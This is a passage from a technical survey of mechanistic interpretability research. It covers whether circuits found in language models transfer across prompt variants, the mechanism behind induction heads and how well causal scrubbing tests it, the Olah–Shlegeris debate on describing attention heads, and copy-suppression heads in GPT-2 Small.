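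The most striking drop is in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts that list eight items in eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that at 0.80.) The first-item circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on items two to seven, so its score dropped sharply only on the last item. The eighth-item circuit scored at least 0.86 on every position. All three entity-binding pairs that failed in both directions also involve the eighth item, so the end of the list may be a special case.

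Three of the other four double failures, one in each model, come from replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 Small the shortfalls were 27.0 and 12.7 points, against a floor of 4.0. The new prompts end in "Person", which has already appeared three times followed by a letter. The model can therefore continue a repeated phrase, which it can't do in the name sentences, so the change may involve more than vocabulary. Some of the other double failures are marginal. In Qwen, the eighth-item circuit fell short on fourth-item questions by 5.9 points, against a floor of 5.3.

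The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. But the noise floor covers only chance variation in the test prompts, and a second search on fresh prompts of the same variant could also return a different circuit with a different score.

The test also counts a circuit as failing only if it scores too low. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the full model scores 1 by definition, and the test counted this as a successful transfer. On DoubleIO prompts, a much smaller overshoot was taken as a sign that the circuit no longer explained the model. By that standard, even the count of 43 is too high.

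### One faithful circuit from two tasks

Each of these circuits came from prompts of a single kind. In a separate experiment, Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
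| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is nearly useless on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It does this by combining the two: 28% of its connections are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The search averages each connection's score over all the prompts, so a connection that matters a lot for half of them can still reach the top 5%.

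A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a model uses a single mechanism across a dataset. This holds even when the tasks are mixed unevenly. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on a dataset of 30% indirect object sentences and 70% repeated sequences reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on the indirect object sentences. Circuits found on mixed data often score well on each task, but not always. With a cruder scoring method, the circuit for mixed addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

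Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts on which the same connections score highly before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, this mostly recovered the two variants without labels. All the indirect object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. For the other 129 pairs, circuits from these groups separated the variants no more consistently than circuits from random splits, so the common one-way cases remain ambiguous.

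### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

If averaging over prompts can hide a second mechanism, one remedy is not to average. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt, with no patching. It starts from the score that decides how much position i attends to position j, before normalisation. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits W_QK into simple parts, so that the score becomes a sum:

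score = Σ_k σ_k · (x_i · u_k) · (v_k · x_j)

Each term depends on one direction, u_k, in the residual stream at i and one direction, v_k, at j, and is weighted by σ_k. A candidate signal is what an earlier component writes along one of these directions. The researchers remove the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They then do the same for the attention of the heads that wrote those signals, and so on back through the model. For an indirect object prompt in GPT-2 Small, this produces a graph of about 85 nodes and 154 connections.

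This method found that the circuits in GPT-2 Small split by name order, but it did not find the same split in Pythia-160M, where the circuits varied with smaller changes of wording. In both models, the same heads received different signals on different kinds of prompt. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the components again stayed largely the same while the signals often changed. A description such as "attends to the unrepeated name" can therefore be correct for both ABBA and BABA sentences even though the head finds that name in two different ways.

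The score grids of Rai and colleagues include a transfer test between these two orders in GPT-2 Small. On BABA sentences, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 and the BABA circuit 0.85. On ABBA sentences, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. A slower search that ablates each connection directly gave the same pattern. So name order matters in this model, but the BABA circuit covers both orders about as well as the separate circuits do. In Qwen, the two circuits' scores differed by at most 0.04 on either order.

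Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a comprehensive task circuit may be unattainable, because circuits depend on the sentence template and nobody can list every template for a task. In GPT-2 Small, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which require the model to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The other tasks they tested, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, also gave template-dependent circuits. They argue that the effect of steering a model through its task circuit will therefore be hard to predict on new templates.

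Different templates give different sets of important connections, which they take as evidence for separate circuits. This evidence would be enough if each mechanism had only one circuit.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one task has one circuit by changing the words in the prompts without changing the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band in the training data, from fairly rare to very common. A fifth drew words in proportion to their frequency. Three independent searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC,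 tests each connection in the model and removes it if ablating it changes the output by less than a threshold.

At first, the circuits appeared specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, it averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 15% of all the connections found in that model appeared in all five conditions.

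But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 0.88 accuracy on their own band and 0.86 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the connections found in only one band, added them to the core of connections common to all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain was 0.756 on the connections' own band and 0.733 on the others, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010.

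The core's performance depends on how strictly one defines it. Connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections present in all five recovered far less, from 71% in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so one search may keep a connection and the next may keep a substitute instead.

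Repeated searches on a single band support this. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet circuits from one search performed as well on another search's test prompts as on their own. For at least this task, a search should not be expected to find one particular set of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the circuits as samples from a class of equivalent ones.

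In a test that didn't involve circuits, they also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The later layers could evidently use the copied vector whichever band it came from.

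### Keeping the connections or keeping the components

Source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, doesn't reveal some of this variation. Suppose a search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing connections. A source-level evaluation leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit, whereas an edge-level evaluation ablates the other 49.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core, the connections present in all five conditions, at both edge level and source level. In Pythia-1.4b, the core answered only about 12% of prompts correctly at edge level, and its accuracy was 85 percentage points higher at source level. The gap was smaller in smaller models, down to 22 points in Pythia-70m. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that the core is almost a complete circuit, even though the score comes largely from connections that the search did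 not select. For the same reason, the source-level test could hide a difference between two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently.

### A task with two known mechanisms

Failing to find specialisation is informative only if the tests could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates whether the model should find an earlier occurrence of the query word and copy what followed it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers on the task, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

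In these six models, the same search and transfer tests gave a very different result. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 0.577. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference, with one rule in the heads and the other in the MLPs, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect subtle ones. The circuits also treat each connection as either present or absent at all token positions, so they could not reveal a difference that depends on position, such as the one behind S2 Hacking. Word frequency is a mild change, since the prompts all have the same layout and call for the same rule, whereas most of the variants in the work of Rai and colleagues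 change the layout, the wording or the number of candidates.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, which again varied only word frequency, gave similar results. Connections specific to one frequency band helped on other bands 94–99% as much as on their own. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap for the same task, but they compared different templates, so the two findings are compatible. However, the replication means that low overlap cannot show whether those templates use different mechanisms. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would test this more directly.

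### When a different circuit means a different mechanism

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Result of swapping them |
|---|---|---|
| Two searches on one frequency band, Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | No loss |
| Different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | Accuracy of 0.86 instead of 0.88 |
| Three people and a distracting clause, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | Shortfalls of 6.4 and 24.2 points |
| Names and letters, GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | Shortfalls of 12.7 and 27.0 points |
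| Copying and memorised answers, small transformers | 0.21 | Accuracy of 0.58 instead of 1.00 |

Overlap is not strictly comparable between rows, since the circuits differ in size and come from different search methods. Still, the circuits in the third row overlap more than those in the first two, and they are the ones that fail. The 136 pairs of Rai and colleagues, which all used one method and one circuit size, also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. It was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that failed both ways, but even circuits from two halves of a single variant's prompts overlapped at only 0.58.

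A different set of connections is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. A circuit's failure to transfer to other prompts is better evidence, because it shows that the circuit lacks something the model needs there. The evidence is strongest when each circuit fails by a wide margin on the other's prompts, as with names and letters in GPT-2 Small.

When circuits transfer well in only one direction, the reason can be their size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, while circuits from the bands of more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits keeping more connections. On subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

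The one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found might come from differences in circuit quality. Size cannot explain them, since all the circuits keep 5% of the connections. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on BABA sentences scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52. The BABA circuit also outscored the circuits for three-person sentences and for sentences with a distracting clause on those circuits' own prompts. Some searches probably found a better 5% than others, in which case a poor circuit's failure to transfer is weak evidence about the model.

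The two groups also disagree partly about how well a circuit must perform on other prompts to count as transferring. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words from the copying task in Pythia-160M and reported a transfer efficiency of 96.7% between the standard circuit and the new one. On the standard prompts, the new circuit was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the standard circuit. Under the other group's rule, that 12-point shortfall might well have counted as a one-way failure.

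Small shortfalls in faithfulness call for extra caution because the scores can rank circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They attribute this to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive, so a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs well. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected the order in 96 of 100 persistent cases. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on ablating the rest of the model, and it tests whether the answers match, not whether the mechanism is right.

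### Circuits for different tasks

A circuit found for one task may not be specific to that task. An earlier study by Merullo and colleagues found extensive overlap between the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, indirect object identification and a task about the colours of objects. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. This overlap suggested that models reuse general-purpose parts, but the study compared whole heads and ran only one circuit search per task.

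In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used ablation to test whether one task has one circuit. They studied five models of two to four billion parameters on six tasks, ranging from addition and indirect object identification to science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples. These circuits were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG as the attribution method, the task circuit included a median of 88.6% of the components important for a single example.

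Li and Subramani found that circuits were largely not specific to their tasks. For each of six tasks, they ablated the task's own circuit, then each of the other five tasks' circuits, and compared the drops in accuracy. With EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Ablating random components of the same number and type usually reduced accuracy less than ablating the circuit, which suggests that the circuits contain important parts of the model, but that these parts matter for nearly all the tasks tested.

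This result and that of the mixing experiment, where the addition circuit was useless for entity binding, can both hold because two tasks can depend on the same components but use different connections between those components. Rai and colleagues selected individual connections and checked whether they were sufficient, while Li and Subramani selected whole components and checked whether the model could do without them.

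Li and Subramani also divided the MLP blocks into individual neurons. Ablating a task's neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the important neurons varied from example to example. The task circuit contained a median of only about 4% of the neurons important for a single example. The circuit found also depends heavily on the attribution method. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

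The main limitation for claims about attention heads is that these circuits contain so many MLP blocks. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, so the ablations there include very few heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that the components shared across tasks were also mostly MLP blocks, and that the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles.

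## Induction heads on random tokens and on ordinary text

Induction heads, the best-known attention heads with a general-purpose role, continue repeated text. If token B came after token A earlier in a text, and A now appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. The rule applies to any A and B, so it should work even on strings that a model has never seen. Researchers have found that it holds well on random tokens. On ordinary text, the same heads match more loosely and use more information than the rule requires.

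### The rule and the two heads behind it

Suppose a novel mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the induction rule predicts "ley", the token that followed the first "urs".

A head in the first layer can't do this on its own. It would have to select the first "ley" because of the token before it, but at that stage the vector at "ley" holds only "ley" and its position. Elhage and colleagues found that a transformer with two layers of heads can solve the problem with one head in each:

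1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the first "ley" now also records that "urs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" compares its own token with these records. The record at "ley" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

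Write e_A for the code of token A, A′ for the current token, and W_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The part of the attention score that does the matching is then

score from A′ to B ≈ e_A′ · W_QK · W_prev · e_A

and it is high when A′ and A are the same token. B does not appear in this expression, so the head can find the right position whatever token stands there. The copying step, in turn, depends only on B. Together the two steps can handle pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

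### Repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, identified induction heads in larger models by their behaviour instead of their mechanism. The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains the difference. Olsson and colleagues ran models on repeated strings of random tokens and gave each head two scores. The prefix-matching score is the head's attention from the second A to the B that followed the first A. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of B compared with other tokens. Both scores are needed because a head could attend to B but lower its logit.

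In ordinary text, a model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" from memory, whether or not the name has appeared earlier in the text. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, the model has no such memory to use, and almost nothing except the repetition helps it predict the next token. A head's high score on these sequences is therefore good evidence that its rule does not depend on familiar words.

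Strings of random tokens are far outside the training distribution, yet induction heads still perform induction on them. The doubt is whether induction is their main function on ordinary text. The post suggests that some heads may do complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens remove everything else they could use. Name movers raised the opposite doubt, because they were found on simple English sentences and their description might not have held on stranger inputs.

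The indirect object circuit shows how much the scores can leave out. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues called induction heads, are in the top 10% on both scores, but so are the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. By the random-token test, all four are induction heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", however, they do different things:

- At the second "John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", as the induction rule requires, but they matter because they signal that "John" is a repeat.
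- At the last word, "to", the rule would lead to "the", because the earlier "to" came before "the store". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead.

The random-token scores didn't reveal either role. They also can't distinguish exact matching from several looser kinds. Two copies of a token have the same spelling, sound and meaning, so a head that matched words by meaning could still attend to the right place in a repeated random string. A test that distinguishes these rules needs inputs for which they give different results, such as a word and its translation.

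Olsson and colleagues found that when a text gives the same sentence in several languages, some heads with high induction scores seem to track the corresponding words, even when the languages order adjectives and nouns differently. Other heads with high scores do not, and a researcher could not have predicted this difference from how the heads behave on random strings.

### What the scores imply about in-context learning

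Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. "Some common confusion about induction heads" warns that people often combine this claim with the two-head mechanism, as if researchers had shown that the mechanism accounts for most in-context learning. Researchers found the mechanism in small models without MLPs, while the claim about in-context learning concerns any head that scores highly on random tokens.

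Ablating a head removes everything it does. If a model uses context less well after losing its high-scoring heads, those heads matter, but they could have helped by repeating earlier text literally, matching translations, or steering other heads.

The scores may also miss heads that use context. In a comment under the post, its author described a different test on GPT-2 Small. Researchers replaced the distant part of one head's input with text from an unrelated passage and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on the distant text but had low induction scores. The author did not know what those heads were doing, or whether they were performing some form of induction that occurs only on natural text.

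### How much the two-head mechanism explains

Redwood Research tested the mechanism itself on ordinary text in its *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022). Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a mechanism using resample ablations. Researchers replace the values on every path that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from another text, then check how well the model still predicts. If the hypothesis is right, predictions should be about as good as before.

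The model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns on text such as "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, although it sometimes attended to the current token or the start of the text.

The researchers took test passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and cut each one off at a token from a chosen list. The list contained tokens after which induction tends to help much more than knowing which tokens often come next. The researchers did not check whether induction gave the right answer in individual passages, so the sample favours induction but also includes cases where it fails.

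They measured the model's loss, which is higher when it gives the actual next token a lower probability. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads received an unrelated passage, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore reduced the loss by 0.053 on these inputs, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of that reduction survived:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

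The first hypothesis closely followed the textbook mechanism. It split the induction heads' input into queries, keys and values. The queries, which determine what a head looks for, should come only from the current token. The keys, which are compared with the queries, should come only from the previous-token head's copy of the token before each earlier position. The values, which the OV circuit copies, should come only from the attended token. Testing these claims one at a time recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the reduction, respectively, while testing them together recovered 35%.

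The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times.

**Average effects of the first layer.** Most first-layer heads give some attention to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads may have adapted to this change. The test of the second hypothesis therefore restored the other first-layer heads' processing of the relevant token, but took their attention patterns from an unrelated passage so that the patterns could carry no information about the text being predicted. This raised the share recovered to 62%.

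An induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens match, as "D" and "urs" both match the earlier name in the Dursley example. Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the share to 76%.

Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to all the copies of that word. An attention pattern borrowed from another passage points to the wrong places, because the copies there are in different positions. When the researchers ran these heads and the previous-token head normally, they recovered 91%. But this hypothesis places few constraints on what those heads do, so it is easier to satisfy.

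In the first layer, attending to another copy of a token brings in nearly the same information as attending to the token itself. The last hypothesis therefore took a simpler view of the three heads, treating them as attending only to the current token when forming queries. It was more specific and still recovered 86%.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
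| Average effects of the first layer | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Copy-finding and previous-token heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Copy-finding heads simplified for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

(The study's introduction gives 89% for the refined hypothesis, which matches neither of the last two totals.)

The simple account was nearly right about the values from the start, but it was least accurate about the queries. In this model, then, it describes what the heads copy better than what determines where they attend. Redwood's researchers concluded that where the heads attend depends on information from several sources.

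The 35% in the first result is a score for how much the simple mechanism recovered, not how often the heads do induction. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction. Part of the shortfall came from removing the first layer's ordinary effect on each vector, which left the induction heads with input they were not adapted to. Matching three tokens instead of one is still induction, with a stricter condition. When asked in advance to guess how much the simple mechanism would recover, some of the researchers behind the random-token work gave guesses in roughly the right range.

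The study also leaves most of the training distribution untested. The researchers point out that testing only on these passages is equivalent to making no claim about the rest. An induction head could do something unrelated after other tokens without changing any of the scores in the table.

### Tokens that compete for attention

The results became part of a wider argument about whether one can describe a head without referring to its inputs. The argument began with one-layer transformers, which Elhage and colleagues had called ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token, as in "keep … in mind", where "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". The researchers read tables of these patterns directly from the models' weights.

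Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that the tables leave out the fact that a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. He illustrated this with a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter after Q. No single earlier letter helps, since each of A, B, C and D appears in one string ending in T and one ending in F. A sum of skip-trigrams therefore can't solve the task, because it adds up separate contributions from single earlier letters.

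Two attention heads in one layer can solve it:

- The first head attends to B whenever B is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes T, or to D and writes F.
- The second head attends to A whenever A is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes F, or to D and writes T.

On ACQ, the second head attends to A, so only the first head contributes, and it writes T. On BCQ, the first head attends to B, and the second writes F. C has opposite effects in the two strings, even though each head's response to C itself never changes.

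Something similar could happen in a real model. Shlegeris imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but would give bad suggestions in Python code. The head could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing, which would switch it off in code. A researcher who only listed the nouns it suggests would miss this, and one who saw only its strong attention to Python keywords might not understand it without knowing which tokens occur together in the training data. Shlegeris was therefore sceptical of plans to understand models without reference to their input distribution.

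### A global story and a story about one distribution

Chris Olah, who worked on the framework paper with Elhage, accepted that competition can produce this behaviour and said he had not realised this before. But he still thought of the heads as implementing skip-trigrams that compete for attention. He compared the skip-trigrams to proteins that bind to a target with different strengths. A protein that binds strongly can block a weaker one, but a table of binding strengths still describes both correctly.

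Olah drew two kinds of description from this comparison. A "global story" lists the binding strength of every protein, along with the rule that the stronger binder wins. An "on distribution story" lists which proteins block which others in practice. The on distribution story is shorter and highlights what normally matters, but the global story can also predict what happens when an unusual combination appears.

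In the four-string language, a description limited to the permitted strings might be "answer T after AC or BD, and F after AD or BC". This rule doesn't cover the string ABCQ. From the heads' attention scores, we can predict that on ABCQ the first head attends to B, the second attends to A, and neither writes anything, so the model favours neither T nor F. The scores give a global description, and we can derive the narrower rule from them if we know which four strings are permitted.

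Olah said that data makes a neural network easier to reverse-engineer, just as records of a program running make the program easier to reverse-engineer. Data also helps to distinguish useful behaviour from mistakes such as promoting "keep … in bay", which can't be identified as errors from the weights alone. But Olah's main concern was whether models will be safe on unfamiliar inputs. He worried more about an explanation that holds on a narrow distribution and fails outside it than about one that covers all inputs but omits details.

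He gave an example from his early days at Anthropic, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He soon found interesting patterns and began to form an explanation, but it no longer held when he went back to the full training distribution. The components he had assigned to arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main function.

Olah called this a very casual investigation, much less rigorous than Redwood's work, and gave no measurements. The components might still have done what he thought on arithmetic expressions. If so, the mistake would be treating "does arithmetic" as a full description of a component when it described only one of its uses. A researcher who wants to know how a model adds could still use the narrow finding, but one who ablates the component to stop the model from adding would be wrong to expect nothing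 else to change.

Olah said he might prefer studying a small model trained on a narrow distribution to studying a real model on that distribution. Large models seem to rely heavily on superposition, storing more features than they have separate units for. Components that are inactive on the studied inputs can become active on others and change what the studied parts do. A model trained only on the narrow distribution has less of this hidden behaviour, but it is unclear how much it resembles a larger model.

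The global approach is weaker for deeper models because they have no complete table to read. Researchers have to choose which inputs to examine, and that choice affects what they find.

### One job described badly, or several jobs

A reply to Olah applied his concern to induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had also described what these heads do on a particular set of inputs, those with repeated text, and the heads do an unspecified amount of other work on other inputs. Repeated text is far more common than sentences about Mary and John, but on this view the two descriptions differ only in how much text they cover.

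Olah moderately disagreed. He thought that most induction heads mainly do induction, even if some also do other things. He based this on looking at many random examples from the training data, though he acknowledged that he had not done so rigorously. He thought previous-token heads, especially in larger models, were an even clearer case of heads with a single function.

Olah also distinguished describing a neuron wrongly from polysemanticity, in which a neuron has several jobs. If a researcher decides that a neuron detects golden retrievers, and later learns that it detects floppy ears on many breeds of dog, the first description was wrong, but the neuron still has one job. Olah argued that Redwood's experiments had corrected the description of induction without showing that the heads had other jobs. He said that his group had always expected some induction heads to match longer sequences,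 and had presented the two-head mechanism as the minimal version. The other participant later conceded that the scrubbing results did not bear on whether the heads have several jobs.

The distinction matters when predicting a head's behaviour on new inputs. One can repair a description that is too narrow by widening its condition, for example from "the same token" to "the same three tokens" or "a word with the same meaning". The new condition suggests where else the head will act. But if the head has a second, unrelated function, no change to the first description will reveal it.

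Olah also conceded to the critics that the framework paper had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer models, because of a bug in a library he had written to compare weight matrices. He added that "slightly polysemantic" heads with one strong main role are hard to tell from heads with a single role, and that induction heads may well be slightly polysemantic. He thought a clear main role would be enough for most purposes, since other circuits would then interfere only slightly.

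The critics' best point is that nobody in the exchange had measured how much interference there was. Redwood tested passages that favoured induction, and Olah relied on his impression of random examples. Neither approach measures what share of an induction head's effect on ordinary text comes from induction. Researchers could estimate this by ablating a head across a large random sample of training text and comparing its effect at positions where earlier text matches with its effect everywhere else. They would first have to decide how loose a match can be, because that determines whether translation counts as induction or as a separate function.

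### Rhymes in Claude Haiku 3.5

More recent work shows such a loose match in a production model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for looking at attention heads on a broad range of text, and begins with induction heads in this model. Like the prefix-matching score, its induction score is the average attention from the second A to the earlier B, but the paper computes it on a standard dataset instead of repeated random strings.

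The score identified induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers tended to match more loosely, which the researchers call fuzzy induction. The score does not measure fuzzy induction because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

On a poem, one fuzzy head sometimes behaved like an ordinary induction head. For example, at "'m" in "I'm", it attended to the token after an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention was from both tokens of "gleam", a word that had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

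To find out why, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. A separate model, trained to break down Haiku's internal vectors, provided about 10 million features. At the second token of "gleam", the most important feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line. It interacted with a feature at the attended position that represented a line break after an "ee" sound.

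The OV half was much simpler. The leading feature at the attended position represented a line break, and the corresponding output feature promoted a line break as the next token. So the head attended based on sound, but copied the line break itself. The attended position stored how the preceding line ended, whereas in the textbook mechanism the position after A stores which token came before it.

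The same division appeared in Redwood's two-layer model, where the simple account of the values was nearly right and the account of the queries was not. The agreement is only suggestive, because the models and methods are very different. Still, in both cases a researcher who knew only that the head copies would have correctly predicted its output from its attention, but would have needed to know much more to predict the attention itself.

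Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, the first items of two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". A definition of induction that covers all of these could be "attend to whatever came after something related to the current token", but it makes few predictions until one specifies what counts as related. That seems to vary from head to head, so researchers have to establish it separately for each one.

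For the poetry head, the evidence favours Olah's view that an induction head can have a single function that the literal rule describes too narrowly. The head compares different things when it matches on "I'm" and when it matches "gleam" with "dream", but in both cases it copies from the position after the match. However, these examples were among those on which the head was most active, so they are a poor guide to how often it does something else on ordinary text.

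## A head described across a whole training distribution

In the argument about induction heads, nobody had measured how much of a head's effect on ordinary text its description explains. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. The paper concluded that the head has one main role, stopping the model from repeating earlier words too readily. By the paper's measure, this role explains 76.9% of the head's effect on text resembling GPT-2's training data.

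### Heads that work against the right answer

Studies of narrow tasks had found heads that seem to make the model worse. In the Mary-and-John sentences, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its score. On repeated random tokens, Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend to the same token an induction head would, but lower that token's score. McDougall and colleagues call both kinds negative heads, meaning heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular next tokens.

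They explain the apparent sabotage as copy suppression. The head lowers whatever token the earlier layers are about to copy from the text, and in these tasks the copied token happens to be right. In ordinary text it is often wrong. For "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war", the process has three steps:

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, here "love".
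2. **Attention.** At "and", the head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" can come out on top.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing about the same work, reports that ablating head 10.7 makes the model complete the proverb with "love".

The same steps account for both narrow findings, and they don't depend on names or repeated sequences. In the name sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. On repeated random tokens, the induction heads make the prediction, and head 10.7 lowers the predicted token's logit in the same way.

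McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both tasks to check that the two behaviours go together. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on each task. The correlation excludes heads that show only one of the behaviours. Still, the result for head 10.7 on random tokens is direct evidence that copy suppression carries over to at least one kind of input outside the training distribution.

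### Evidence from the weights

Some of the evidence comes from the head's matrices alone. As with one-layer models, one can multiply matrices to get a table with a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For the OV half, the table is

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

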